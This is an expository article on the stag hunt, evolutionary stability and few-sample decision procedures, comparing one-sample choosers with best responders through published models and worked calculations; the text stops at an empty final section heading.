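# Can Rule-of-Thumb AI Agents Hold Out Against More Rational Rivals in the Stag Hunt?

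## The stag hunt, evolutionary stability and rules of thumb

The stag hunt is a two-player game in which cooperation succeeds only if both players take part. Two hunters each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare, without knowing what the other will do. They can catch the stag only together, but it is worth more to each of them than a hare, which either can catch alone. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, traces the story to Rousseau, whose hunter leaves his post in a deer hunt because a hare comes within reach. Skyrms sees the same structure in Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who get nowhere unless both row.

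The best choice in a stag hunt depends on what the partner will do, so two careful reasoners who doubt each other will both correctly settle for hare. Players who follow a simple rule of thumb, and never consider whether to doubt their partner, may do better. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, worked out a case of this in a close relative of the stag hunt, where a population of players who try each action only once in their heads holds out against newcomers who maximize their expected payoff. They were studying hunter-gatherers, and whether AI agents that use rules of thumb could hold out in the same way depends on the exact payoffs and on which rivals they face.

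### Two equilibria, and how to rank them

Suppose each player gets v = 5 if both hunt stag, h = 2 for hunting hare whatever the partner does, and nothing for hunting stag alone. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing action alone. This game has two in which each player sticks to one action. When both hunt stag, a player who switches to hare drops from 5 to 2, and when both hunt hare, a player who switches to stag drops from 2 to 0.

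A best responder picks the action with the highest expected payoff given her current belief about her partner. If she thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability p, stag is worth 5p to her and hare is worth 2, so she is indifferent at p = h/v = 0.4 and hunts stag above that. Two best responders who each put the probability at 0.3 will compare 1.5 with 2 and hunt hare, which confirms their doubts. Each gets 2 when both could have had 5, though neither has made an error. Had both started at 0.5, the same reasoning would have led them to hunt stag. Skyrms argues more generally that hare hunters become stag hunters only if each changes her beliefs about the others, and that rational choice theory, as usually conceived, does not explain how or why that might happen.

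Joint stag hunting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it gives everyone the highest payoff. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. At p = 0.5, stag is worth v/2 and hare is worth h, so stag is risk-dominant when v > 2h, as it is here (2.5 against 2). But in Skyrms's example, a joint stag is worth 4 and a hare 3, which raises the point of indifference to 0.75 and makes hare risk-dominant.

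Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance reliably predicts what people do. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled data from eight earlier experiments, with 970 subjects and 18 combinations of payoffs, and added an experiment of their own. Joint stag was payoff-dominant in all the earlier games, yet under two of the payoff combinations nobody was hunting stag by the eighth round. In several sessions where stag was not risk-dominant, everyone ended up hunting it. The size of stag's basin of attraction predicted behaviour better. This is the highest probability of the partner hunting hare at which stag is still worth the risk. With v = 5 and h = 2 the basin is 0.6, larger than in all but two of the 18 combinations, so these payoffs favour stag hunting.

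### Rescaled payoffs and the coordination-II game

To compare games with different stakes, theorists subtract the joint-hare payoff from every payoff and divide by the gap between joint stag and joint hare, so that joint stag is worth 1 and joint hare 0. This leaves two payoffs free to vary, S for hunting stag alone and T for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag. In the example, S = (0 − 2)/3 = −2/3 and T = (2 − 2)/3 = 0. Rescaling doesn't change the best responder's choices. Her point of indifference is now −S/(1 − S − T), which is still 0.4 in the example.

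| You hunt | Partner hunts | Stag hunt, v = 5, h = 2 | Same game, rescaled | A coordination-II game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | S = −2/3 | S = −2/3 |
| Hare | Stag | 2 | T = 0 | T = −1 |
| Hare | Hare | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Das Bairagya and Chakraborty define the stag hunt by the order 1 > T ≥ 0 > S. T is 0 when a hare is worth the same whatever the partner does, and positive when, as Skyrms allows, a hare hunter gains from having no competition for the hares. Their main result, however, concerns a game called coordination-II, with the order 1 > 0 > S > T. In that game, the hunter who takes the hare while her partner waits for the stag gets the worst outcome. In the units of the original example, where the deserted partner gets 0, she would have to get less than 0 despite catching a hare. They justify this order psychologically, arguing that people guard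 their reputations and would rather be cheated than cheat.

The change makes stag a much safer choice. Because T is further below zero than S, the point of indifference in a coordination-II game is always below one half (0.25 with the numbers in the table), so stag is always risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. In an ordinary stag hunt, stag is not always risk-dominant. The labels can be confusing because Dal Bó and colleagues define "stag hunt" more broadly, in a way that includes coordination-II games. Their definition requires only that joint stag give a higher payoff than joint hare and that a player who deviates alone from either equilibrium do worse.

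### When a procedure resists invasion

Evolutionary game theory replaces the deliberating individual with a population of types, and the types that earn more become more common through breeding or imitation. If the only types are stag hunters and hare hunters, the dilemma remains. A lone hare hunter among stag hunters earns 2 while the others earn 5, and a lone stag hunter among hare hunters earns 0 while the others earn 2, so whichever type is established keeps out the other. Skyrms concludes that a population of hare hunters cannot switch to hunting stag through this process unless chance disturbances push it away from hunting hare.

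The contest between simple and sophisticated players is a contest between procedures, the rules by which agents turn what they know or have tried into a choice of stag or hare. A best responder may hunt stag with one partner and hare with the next, but she passes on the habit of best responding. In *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, from the early 1990s, Dekel and Scotchmer studied players who inherit rules of this kind and found that those who best-reply to the previous period's population do not necessarily drive out everyone else. To compare procedures, a modeller has each play each of the others, averages the payoffs over the ways a meeting can go, and enters the averages in a procedure matrix.

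Suppose three procedures meet in the stag hunt with v = 5 and h = 2. Procedure A always hunts stag. Procedure B hunts stag in half of its meetings and hare in the other half, and two users of B always do the same thing as each other. Procedure C hunts stag with A and with its own kind, and with B it does whatever B does. The average payoffs to the procedure in each row are:

| | against A | against B | against C |
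|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |

The resident is the procedure that nearly everyone uses, and a mutant is a rare alternative. If π(x | y) is what x earns against y, a resident R is evolutionarily stable when, for every mutant M, either π(R | R) > π(M | R), or the two are equal and π(R | M) > π(M | M). This definition comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith, in the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002). Payoffs against residents count first because most meetings are with residents, and payoffs against mutants only break ties. Heller (2013), in *Stability and Trembles in Extensive-form Games*, also defines a weaker condition, neutral stability, which requires only π(R | M) ≥ π(M | M) in the tie-break. A mutant may then earn as much as the resident against both residents and mutants.

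A population of A is evolutionarily stable against B, because residents earn 5 from one another and a B mutant earns 3.5. It is only neutrally stable against C, since A and C earn 5 in every meeting that does not involve a B. No payoff in this game exceeds 5, so no mutant can do better than a procedure whose users always hunt the stag together. A population of B keeps out A, which earns 2.5 among Bs while the Bs earn 3.5. It does not keep out C, which also earns 3.5 against Bs but earns 5 when it meets another C, while a B that meets a C still gets 3.5. Whether a procedure is stable therefore depends on which mutants the model includes.

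The replicator dynamics describe how each type's share of the population changes over time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a type's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. For small changes this becomes dp/dt = p(W − W̄)/W̄, where p is the type's share, W its payoff and W̄ the average. If the population starts with 90 percent A and 10 percent B, A earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 4.75, B earns 3.5 and the average is 4.625, so A's share rises to 92.4 percent. If it starts with only 30 percent A, A earns 3.25, less than B's 3.5, and A's share falls to 28.5 percent. A and B earn the same when B makes up 60 percent of the population. This is A's invasion barrier against B, the share that would have to switch to B at once before B earned more.

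Under these dynamics, the difference between the two kinds of stability matters for any claim about lasting success. As Heller explains, a population with an evolutionarily stable resident returns to it after any small enough disturbance. With a neutrally stable resident, the population stays close by but may not return, and a series of small disturbances can carry it away. For example, a few Cs among the As neither multiply nor die out, and their later number depends on chance. Modellers often have to settle for neutral stability because, as Bomze and Weibull (1995) observe in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?*, many games of interest to economists have only neutrally stable strategies.

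### Bounded rationality, and what "more rational" means

The study of decision procedures in their own right owes most to Herbert Simon, who worked across economics and psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the textbook economic agent as having complete information about her options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the ability to work out which option is best. In a 1955 paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon proposed replacing this "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that real organisms could manage, given the information they can get and the computing they can do. He later called this bounded rationality.

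Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, distinguished a good answer from a good way of looking for one. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals in the circumstances. For example, the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements is substantively rational however one finds it. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Simon's example was chess, where nobody could compute the best move. A player's skill therefore lay in how she searched, and experts seldom looked at as many as 100 continuations before moving. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, draws a rule for modellers from this idea. If a model's agents violate some requirement of rationality and the modeller gives no reasoning procedure that explains why, the result is a bad model, not a model of bounded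 rationality.

Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, supplied a procedure simple enough to put into a game. Their player tries each action once, in fact or in imagination, and chooses the one that turned out best. A k-sample chooser tries each action k times and compares the averages. She needs no theory of her partner. This looks sensible for someone who knows little beyond her own options, such as a newcomer to town choosing a route to work, and Osborne and Rubinstein defend it on that ground. The defence is weaker for a player who can see the payoff table. The procedure also differs from what Simon had in mind, since a person who tries two things once and keeps the better one has hardly deliberated.

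Such a player may compare S with T, which a best responder never does. This occurs when she tries stag while her partner happens to hunt hare, and tries hare while her partner happens to hunt stag. She then picks hare in the stag hunt, where T is larger, and stag in the coordination-II game, where S is larger.

There is no single scale for how rational her rivals are. Osborne and Rubinstein treat the number of samples as a measure of sophistication, and Das Bairagya and Chakraborty use it to rank a player who samples k + 1 times as more rational than one who samples k times. As k grows without limit, the averages approach the true expected payoffs, so the best responder ranks highest. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty also appeal to consistency, since a best responder obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, while a one-sample chooser breaks some of them because the value she puts on an action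 varies by chance from one trial to the next.

*Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012) models depth of reasoning about other people. A level-1 player best-responds to a partner who is equally likely to take any action, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In a two-action stag hunt, every level makes the risk-dominant choice. With v = 5 and h = 2, level 1 hunts stag because the expected payoff of 2.5 beats the 2 from hare, and each higher level hunts stag because the level below does. With Skyrms's payoffs of 4 and 3, every level hunts hare. Taking more samples, by contrast, can change what a player does even when her belief about her partner stays the same.

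## How choosing from a few samples plays out in a stag hunt

A player who chooses after trying each action a few times responds to luck as well as to the odds. She may hunt stag in a population where a best responder would hunt hare, or the reverse. Whether such choices push a population towards stag depends on the payoffs and the number of trials. The ordinary stag hunt with one trial of each action is a borderline case, in which they push the population towards neither stag nor hare.

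### The procedure and its equilibrium

Suppose a newcomer joins a large population in which a share x hunts stag and the rest hunt hare. In the one-sample version of Osborne and Rubinstein's procedure, she hunts stag once with a randomly drawn partner and hare once with another. She adopts whichever action gave the higher payoff, tossing a coin if they tied, and keeps to it for as long as she stays. A k-sample chooser follows the same rule but tries each action k times and compares the total payoffs.

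In the imagined version, the newcomer runs the trials in her head, drawing on similar games or on what she has seen of other players. Osborne and Rubinstein let the results vary by chance but require the probabilities to match the population's actual behavior, so if 30 percent of the population hunts stag, each imagined partner hunts stag with probability 0.3. She also imagines a separate partner for each trial. Comparing both actions against the same partner would require her to understand that the outcome depends on both players' actions together, and Osborne and Rubinstein's player does not understand this.

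Let w(x) be the probability that a newcomer chooses stag when a share x of the population does. The population is in a sampling equilibrium when w(x) = x, because newcomers then choose stag in the same proportion as the people already there. Osborne and Rubinstein proved that every symmetric two-player game has at least one such equilibrium. With one sample, only the order of the payoffs matters, so raising the reward for hunting stag together from 5 to 500 would change nothing. With two or more samples, the sizes of the payoffs also matter, since a large success can make up for several failures.

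### How the share of stag hunters moves

Osborne and Rubinstein did not model how a population gets to an equilibrium. Sethi (2000), in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, supplied the missing dynamics. People leave the population at random at a steady rate, and newcomers who choose by sampling take their places. If one unit of time is the average length of a stay, the share of stag hunters changes at the rate

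dx/dt = w(x) − x.

The share of agents playing stag rises when newcomers choose stag more often than the present population does. An action can therefore spread while earning less on average than the alternative, which can't happen under the replicator dynamics, if it comes out ahead in enough of the newcomers' comparisons.

With one sample of each action, there are four cases. The table uses the rescaled payoffs, where S is the payoff for hunting stag alone and T is for hunting hare against a stag hunter.

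| Partner in the stag trial | Partner in the hare trial | Probability | Payoffs compared | Choice in the stag hunt | Choice in the coordination-II game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | Hunts stag | x² | 1 and T | Stag | Stag |
| Hunts stag | Hunts hare | x(1 − x) | 1 and 0 | Stag | Stag |
| Hunts hare | Hunts stag | x(1 − x) | S and T | Hare | Stag |
| Hunts hare | Hunts hare | (1 − x)² | S and 0 | Hare | Hare |

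In the stag hunt, the newcomer chooses stag exactly when her partner in the stag trial also hunts stag, so w(x) = x² + x(1 − x) = x. The share of stag hunters therefore has a zero rate of change at every x. Osborne and Rubinstein had already noted that every share is an equilibrium in a game with this order of payoffs (4 for a joint stag, 3 for hunting hare against a stag hunter, 2 for joint hare and 1 for hunting stag alone). Sethi added that nothing brings the population back after a disturbance. In a finite population, the share changes by chance until everyone does the same thing, and the probability that everyone ends up hunting stag equals the initial share of stag hunters.

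In the coordination-II game, where T is below S, newcomers also choose stag when their stag trial fails and their hare trial meets a stag hunter. This adds x(1 − x) to the probability of choosing stag, which gives w(x) = 2x − x² and dx/dt = x(1 − x). The share of stag hunters then rises from any starting point above zero, and takes about nine average stays to go from 1 percent to 99 percent. A population of only hare hunters is still in equilibrium, because nobody ever meets a stag hunter. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty apply the same formula for w(x) to two players' beliefs about each other.

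The best responder's point of indifference does not explain this difference. Osborne and Rubinstein observe that adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs against one particular action of her partner does not change the Nash equilibria but can change the sampling equilibria. For example, suppose each player in the stag hunt with v = 5 and h = 2 is charged 2.5 whenever her partner hunts stag, whatever she does. Joint stag now pays 2.5, joint hare 2, hunting stag alone 0, and hunting hare against a stag hunter −0.5, which is the payoff order of a coordination-II game. A best responder ignores the charge, since she cannot avoid it by changing her action, and she is still indifferent when 40 percent of partners hunt stag. But one-sample choosers, who had no tendency to move in the original game, now all end up hunting stag. They try each action with a different partner, so they can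 blame hare hunting for a charge they would have paid with that partner either way.

### Two or more samples in the ordinary stag hunt

The following figures are a fresh calculation from Osborne and Rubinstein's definition, not a published result. Suppose a hare is worth h whatever the partner does. All k hare trials then bring the same payoff, for a total of kh, and only the stag trials vary. If j of the k partners in the stag trials hunt stag, those trials bring jv. The newcomer therefore chooses stag when j is greater than kh/v. Since each partner hunts stag with probability x,

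w(x) = the probability that a binomial(k, x) count exceeds kh/v,

plus half the probability that it exactly equals kh/v, to allow for the coin toss. With v = 5 and h = 2, the count must exceed 0.4k.

| Samples of each action | Successes needed to choose stag | w(x) | Where the population goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | Nowhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2x − x² | All stag, from any x above 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3x² − 2x³ | All stag if x starts above 0.50, all hare if below |
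| 4 | 2 | 6x² − 8x³ + 3x⁴ | The same, divided at 0.23 |
| 6 | 3 | Probability of 3 or more successes in 6 | The same, divided at 0.35 |
| Very many | Just over 40 percent | Close to 0 or 1 | The same, divided close to 0.40 |

The two-sample population can reach all-stag even from a point where stag is the worse choice. If 20 percent hunt stag, the average payoff is 1 for stag and 2 for hare, so every best responder would hunt hare. But 36 percent of two-sample choosers have at least one success in their two stag trials, so their total is at least 5 from stag and 4 from hare. They choose stag, and the share of stag hunters rises. Stag is a mistake for them at first, but it becomes the better choice once enough of the population hunts it.

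A third sample removes this effect at low shares. One success in three brings 5, less than the 6 from three hares, so a newcomer now needs two successes. When 20 percent of the population hunts stag, only about 10 percent of three-sample choosers get two, and the share of stag hunters falls. As samples are added, the dividing line moves unevenly towards the best responder's 0.4, because the required number of successes must be a whole number. Four samples also require two successes, which are much easier to get in four tries than in three. With large samples the rounding matters less, and the line approaches 0.4. This agrees with Osborne and Rubinstein's general proof that any limit of sampling equilibria, as the number of samples grows, is a Nash equilibrium.

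With k ≥ 2 samples, hare hunting is unstable exactly when v > kh, leaving ties aside. Suppose that only a tiny share x of the population hunts stag. A newcomer who makes k stag trials meets one stag hunter with a probability of about kx, and two or more with a probability of order x², which is negligible. If v > kh, one success is enough for her to choose stag, so newcomers choose stag about k times as often as the existing population does, and the share of stag hunters grows. If she needs two or more successes, almost no newcomer chooses stag, and the few stag hunters die out. With one sample, the multiplier k is 1, so the share of stag hunters stays constant. With v = 5 and h = 2, k = 2 is the only sample size above one that meets the condition.

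Two samples do not always favour stag. With Skyrms's payoffs of 4 for a joint stag and 3 for a hare, one success in two stag hunts earns 4, while two hares earn 6. A newcomer therefore chooses stag only if both hunts succeed, so w(x) = x², and the population moves to all-hare unless everybody hunts stag at the start. In general, two-sample choosers in a game with a fixed hare payoff move to whichever equilibrium is risk-dominant. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) gives a related result for players who see k opponents' actions and then choose with random error. If one action in a two-action coordination game is best whenever at least one of the k opponents takes it, the game has only one equilibrium, which approaches the risk-dominant one as the error vanishes. Stag meets this condition, again, when v is large enough relative to kh.

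Extra samples can also bring hare back in the coordination-II game. In the version with the charge of 2.5, meeting a stag hunter in a hare trial lowers the hare total by 2.5, exactly as much as meeting one in a stag trial raises the stag total. Both sets of trials are therefore equally informative, and a k-sample chooser in this game behaves like a 2k-sample chooser in the original stag hunt. With one sample, the population moves to all-stag, as it does with two samples in the original. With two samples in this game, it returns to all-hare if fewer than about 23 percent hunt stag. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty note that all-hare can be stable with two samples for some values of S and T. Their formulas imply that this happens when S, the payoff for hunting stag alone, is below −1 and T, the payoff for deserting a partner, is lower than S but less than twice as negative.

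### Stability in other games

In a strict equilibrium, anyone who deviates alone does worse. Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019), in *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, found that such an equilibrium need not be stable when players choose by testing actions, though evolutionary models usually treat it as safe. The population does stay there if nothing disturbs it. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2022), in *Stability of strict equilibria in best experienced payoff dynamics*, worked out the conditions for a game in which two players who choose the same action get that action's payoff and mismatched players get nothing. With two or more trials, an equilibrium is stable if its payoff times the number of trials exceeds the highest payoff in the game, and unstable if the product is smaller. For hare, this gives the same dividing line, v = kh, even though a hare hunter who meets a stag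 hunter gets nothing in their game. When the product exactly equals the highest payoff, stability can depend on whether players break ties by tossing a coin or by keeping their current action.

Adding samples beyond two never makes a strict equilibrium less stable. In *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2021) proved that each strict equilibrium has a threshold number of samples. It is stable if agents take at least that many, and unstable if they take at least two but fewer than the threshold. For hare hunting with v = 5 and h = 2, the threshold is three.

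Their main result shows that taking fewer samples does not always produce more cooperation. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −l. With one sample of each action, a player chooses cooperation only if the cooperation trial meets a cooperator and the defection trial meets a defector. The probability of this is x(1 − x), where x is now the share of cooperators. This is always less than x, so cooperation dies out from any mixed starting point. With k samples of each action, where k is at least 2 and g and l are both below 1/(k − 1), the population instead settles at between 28 and 50 percent cooperation.

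This happens because, when g and l are this small, a newcomer cooperates whenever she meets more cooperators in her cooperation trials than in her defection trials. When the share of cooperators, x, is small, the probability of this is about kx, which is greater than x, so the share grows. But both sets of trials are drawn from the same population, so the cooperation trials include more cooperators than the defection trials at most half the time, which keeps the share below 50 percent. Defection becomes stable again when l exceeds 1/(k − 1). For any given g and l, everyone therefore returns to defection if newcomers take enough samples.

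The number of hunters also matters. If it takes three hunters to catch a stag, a one-sample chooser succeeds in her stag trial only when both her partners hunt stag. With a fixed hare payoff, this gives w(x) = x², and a population that would not change in the two-player game ends up all hunting hare. Arigapudi and colleagues found a similar effect in coordination games where everyone must choose the same action to get anything. In those games, with three or more players, every strict equilibrium is stable for any number of samples, because one lucky meeting is never enough to make another action look better.

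### Sampling payoffs and sampling actions

Osborne and Rubinstein's player samples her own payoffs, but in other models players sample other people's actions. An action sampler observes k members of the population, uses their behaviour to estimate everyone's, and best-responds to that estimate. To do this, she has to know how both players' actions determine the payoffs. Sandholm and colleagues stress that a payoff sampler need not even know she is playing a game.

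When the hare payoff is fixed, the two kinds of sampler behave alike. An action sampler who sees j stag hunters among k people estimates that stag is worth jv/k and compares it with h, which is the same test a payoff sampler applies to her stag trials. They differ in the coordination-II game. An action sampler who sees one person copies that person, since the best response to stag is stag and the best response to hare is hare. For her w(x) = x, so the population does not climb to all-stag. She never compares S with T, because she judges both actions against the same observation. One-sample choosers therefore have an advantage in the coordination-II game only if they try each action with a different partner, or imagine doing so.

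*Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025) uses action sampling to study populations in which people take samples of different sizes. If everyone takes the same number of samples (at least two), the population almost always ends up with everyone hunting stag or everyone hunting hare. If some people take small samples and others very large ones, the population can stay at a mixture in which many pairs fail to coordinate. In one example, with the same incentives as v = 5 and h = 2, a stable mixture exists when between 50 and 60 percent of people take two samples and the rest have almost perfect information.

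Suppose 55 percent of the population are two-sample choosers. If fewer than 40 percent of the population hunts stag at the start, all the well-informed people hunt hare, and the share of stag hunters settles at about 18 percent. About a third of the two-sample choosers then hunt stag, earning 0.9 on average, when hunting hare would earn them 2. If everyone were a two-sample chooser, the whole population would end up hunting stag. The well-informed minority prevents this by responding correctly to the present odds. To explain why people who rely on small samples do not learn better or disappear, Arigapudi and colleagues suggest that some markets have a steady inflow of beginners, such as first-time house buyers, and that people tend to trust small samples too much.

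### Do people behave like samplers?

Das Bairagya and Chakraborty support their use of sampling with experiments in which it predicted human choices better than Nash equilibrium did. The largest such comparison is Selten and Chmura's *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games* (2008). They had 108 groups of eight people each play one of 12 two-action games for 200 rounds with changing partners, then compared how often players chose each action with the predictions of five theories. Impulse balance equilibrium, in which players lean towards whatever would have earned more in the previous round, came first. Payoff sampling came second and action sampling third. Quantal response equilibrium, in which players make errors but make the ones that lose them more less frequently, came fourth, and Nash equilibrium came last.

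The ranking depended on several calculation errors. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) corrected them in a comment published under the same title, and concluded that Nash equilibrium fits clearly worst and the other four theories about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but argued in their reply that both kinds of sampling still do somewhat better than quantal response equilibrium. Sampling equilibrium therefore fits much better than Nash equilibrium, but little or no better than other theories of imperfect choice.

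This is only indirect evidence about the stag hunt. Each of the 12 games has a single equilibrium, in which both players randomize, so players never have to choose between a good equilibrium and a safe one. The best-fitting number of samples was also six for each action, not one or two. In the stag hunt with v = 5 and h = 2, six-sample choosers all end up playing hare if fewer than about 35 percent start with stag, which is close to the 40 percent threshold for best responders. The estimate of six is also uncertain. Selten and colleagues report that the best-fitting number of payoff samples ranged from one to six across the data sets in the dispute, and they doubt that a parameter that varies so much reflects how people actually choose.

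Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich think two or three samples are more realistic for laboratory subjects, because testing actions takes money and effort. In 29 sessions of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, from 16 papers, people cooperated 37 percent of the time on average. With two or three samples, their theory predicts 24 to 33 percent cooperation when l, the loss from being the only cooperator, is small enough, and none when it is larger. The theory also correctly implies that cooperation falls as l rises and hardly depends on the gain from defecting against a cooperator. If people instead made quantal-response errors, cooperation would fall as either the loss or the gain rose. But Arigapudi and colleagues acknowledge that other theories, including concern for the partner's payoff, can also explain the 37 percent average.

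The human experiments closest to a stag hunt use games in which each group member chooses an effort level and the result depends on the lowest level chosen. Izquierdo and Izquierdo compared sampling dynamics with 1990 experiments on these games by Van Huyck and colleagues. Pairs tended towards the highest effort, while groups of about 15 fell to the lowest within ten rounds. One-sample dynamics show a similar pattern. With two players, the highest effort can persist, and the lowest is unstable if there are enough effort levels. With more than two players, the highest effort is unstable and the lowest is stable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who makes little effort.

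The match is weakest for two players, the case that corresponds to the stag hunt. The pairs who reached the highest effort kept the same partner throughout, whereas in sampling dynamics players meet a new partner each time. When Van Huyck and colleagues changed the pairs after every round, they found no stable pattern of behaviour. Izquierdo and Izquierdo caution that many such experiments do not fit the evolutionary setting of their model, and that other factors probably influenced the results.

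## The model in which few-sample choosers resist best responders

In August 2025 Das Bairagya and Chakraborty modeled a population containing both one-sample choosers and best responders, and worked out which procedure could drive out the other. Hunters in the model meet in pairs, and each settles on an expectation of what her partner will do and hunts accordingly. Procedures that earn more become more common. The result depends almost entirely on how often each kind of pair settles on hunting hare.

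### Why the stag hunt becomes a coordination-II game

Das Bairagya and Chakraborty use the coordination-II game because they think hunter-gatherers cared a great deal about their reputations. A hunter who breaks off to catch a hare has something to eat, but the others now know that she deserts her partners.

Das Bairagya and Chakraborty cite Tomasello, Melis and colleagues' *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2012) on the importance of reputation. Tomasello and colleagues also treat early human foraging as a stag hunt. They argue that people evolved to be good at spotting cheaters, and therefore to worry about being thought laggards themselves. They say the main temptation to cheat arises in hunts with more people than the kill requires. But they add that in pairs and trios everyone would notice a laggard, and that hunters who depended on partners to survive could not risk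 a bad reputation. This supports a low value for T. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty themselves add the further claim that deserting is worse than being deserted.

The two accounts differ on how humans came to coordinate. Tomasello and colleagues credit communication, joint commitment and the ability to reason about what a partner knows. The unreflective stag hunters in their account are chimpanzees. In one experiment, each chimpanzee had to permanently give up a modest food to work with a partner for a better one, and about 90 percent of the time she ran for the better food without checking what the partner was doing.

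### How a pair comes to expect stag or hare

Let x be the first hunter's belief that the second will hunt stag, and y the second hunter's belief about the first. Each hunter runs the encounter through her head again and again. After m rounds the first hunter's belief becomes

x(m + 1) = [m · x(m) + r] / (m + 1),

where r is 1 if the second hunter, holding her current belief y(m), would choose stag, and 0 if she would choose hare. A tie counts as one half. The second hunter updates y in the same way from the first hunter's imagined choices. A belief is therefore a running average of what the partner has done in the imagined rounds, as in the learning rule that economists call fictitious play.

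The first hunter's imagination draws on what the second hunter believes, which is a little odd. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty offer another reading for bands of a few dozen people, in which hunters watch each other's everyday choices and update from those. The equations stay the same.

A one-sample chooser's choice varies by chance, so the next step is to replace each choice by its probability. If τ is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, the average beliefs follow the mean-field equations

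dx/dτ = w₂(y) − x and dy/dτ = w₁(x) − y.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities that the first and second hunters choose stag, given their beliefs. For a one-sample chooser in the coordination-II game, w(x) is again 2x − x², rather than x as in the ordinary stag hunt. For a best responder, w is 0 when her belief is below her point of indifference and 1 when it is above.

Das Bairagya and Chakraborty checked this shortcut against the random process for two one-sample choosers, with S = −0.5 and T = −1.5. They started from a grid of 100 × 100 combinations of beliefs and ran 100, 10,000 and then a million rounds. With each longer run, more starting points had come close to joint stag, until nearly all of them were heading there. Progress is slow when both beliefs are close to zero, because time in the equations is logarithmic, so the beliefs only double each time the number of rounds doubles.

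In every pair, the hunters end up either both expecting stag and hunting it, which earns them 1 each, or both expecting hare and hunting it, which earns them 0. Only this final outcome counts towards their payoffs, so nobody receives S or T in the basic model. To get a single payoff for each pairing of procedures, Das Bairagya and Chakraborty average over all starting beliefs, treating every combination of x and y as equally likely. If these combinations are plotted as points in a unit square, the average payoff is the area of the region from which both hunters end up hunting stag.

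### Three pairings, with S = −1 and T = −1.5

Das Bairagya and Chakraborty illustrate the model with S = −1 and T = −1.5. The best responder's point of indifference is then 1/(1 + 1 + 1.5) = 2/7, or about 0.29. The areas below follow from the mean-field equations.

When two one-sample choosers play each other, each hunter's probability of choosing stag is higher than her belief that the other will choose it, so beliefs can settle only at certainty. The pair reaches joint stag from every starting point except the corner where both are certain of hare. That corner is a single point with no area, so the average payoff over starting points is 1.

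**Two best responders.** If both beliefs start above 2/7, both hunters choose stag in every imagined round and both beliefs climb to 1. If both start below 2/7, both fall to 0. The remaining case has one hunter on each side of the line. Suppose x is above 2/7 and y is below it. The first hunter chooses stag and the second chooses hare, so x falls while y rises, and whichever belief crosses 2/7 first decides the outcome. In the time that x shrinks by some factor, the gap between y and 1 shrinks by the same factor. Setting each belief equal to 2/7 shows that y crosses first when

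5x + 2y > 2.

The starting beliefs that lead to joint hare therefore form a square with sides of 2/7 and an area of 4/49, plus two triangles beside it. Each triangle has a base from 2/7 to 2/5 and a height of 2/7, for an area of 4/245. The total is 4/35, or 11.4 percent of all starting beliefs, so two best responders earn 31/35 on average, about 0.886.

**One of each.** Let x be the one-sample chooser's belief about the best responder, and y the best responder's belief about her. The best responder chooses stag only while y is above 2/7, and y rises only while it is below 2x − x². When y is exactly 2/7, its direction depends on whether 2x − x² is above 2/7, which happens when x is above

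x* = 1 − √(5/7) ≈ 0.155.

Tracing the paths that lead to this turning point gives the border between success and failure:

- If x is below 0.155, the pair ends in joint hare when y is below 2/7 + (x* − x)².
- If x is between 0.155 and 0.452, it ends in joint hare when y is below x[2 − 2x* + x − 2 ln(x/x*)].
- If x is above 0.452, it always reaches joint stag.

Integrating under the border gives a failing area of 0.0987. Nearly all of that, 0.0975, lies below the best responder's threshold, and a sliver of 0.0012 lies just above it, where her belief starts high enough for stag but slips before her partner's has risen. The mixed pair therefore earns 0.901 on average. Both members get this amount, because they always end up doing the same thing. These results make up the procedure matrix:

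| | against a one-sample chooser | against a best responder |
|---|---|---|
| One-sample chooser | 1 | 0.901 |
| Best responder | 0.901 | 0.886 |

### Why the best responder gets stuck

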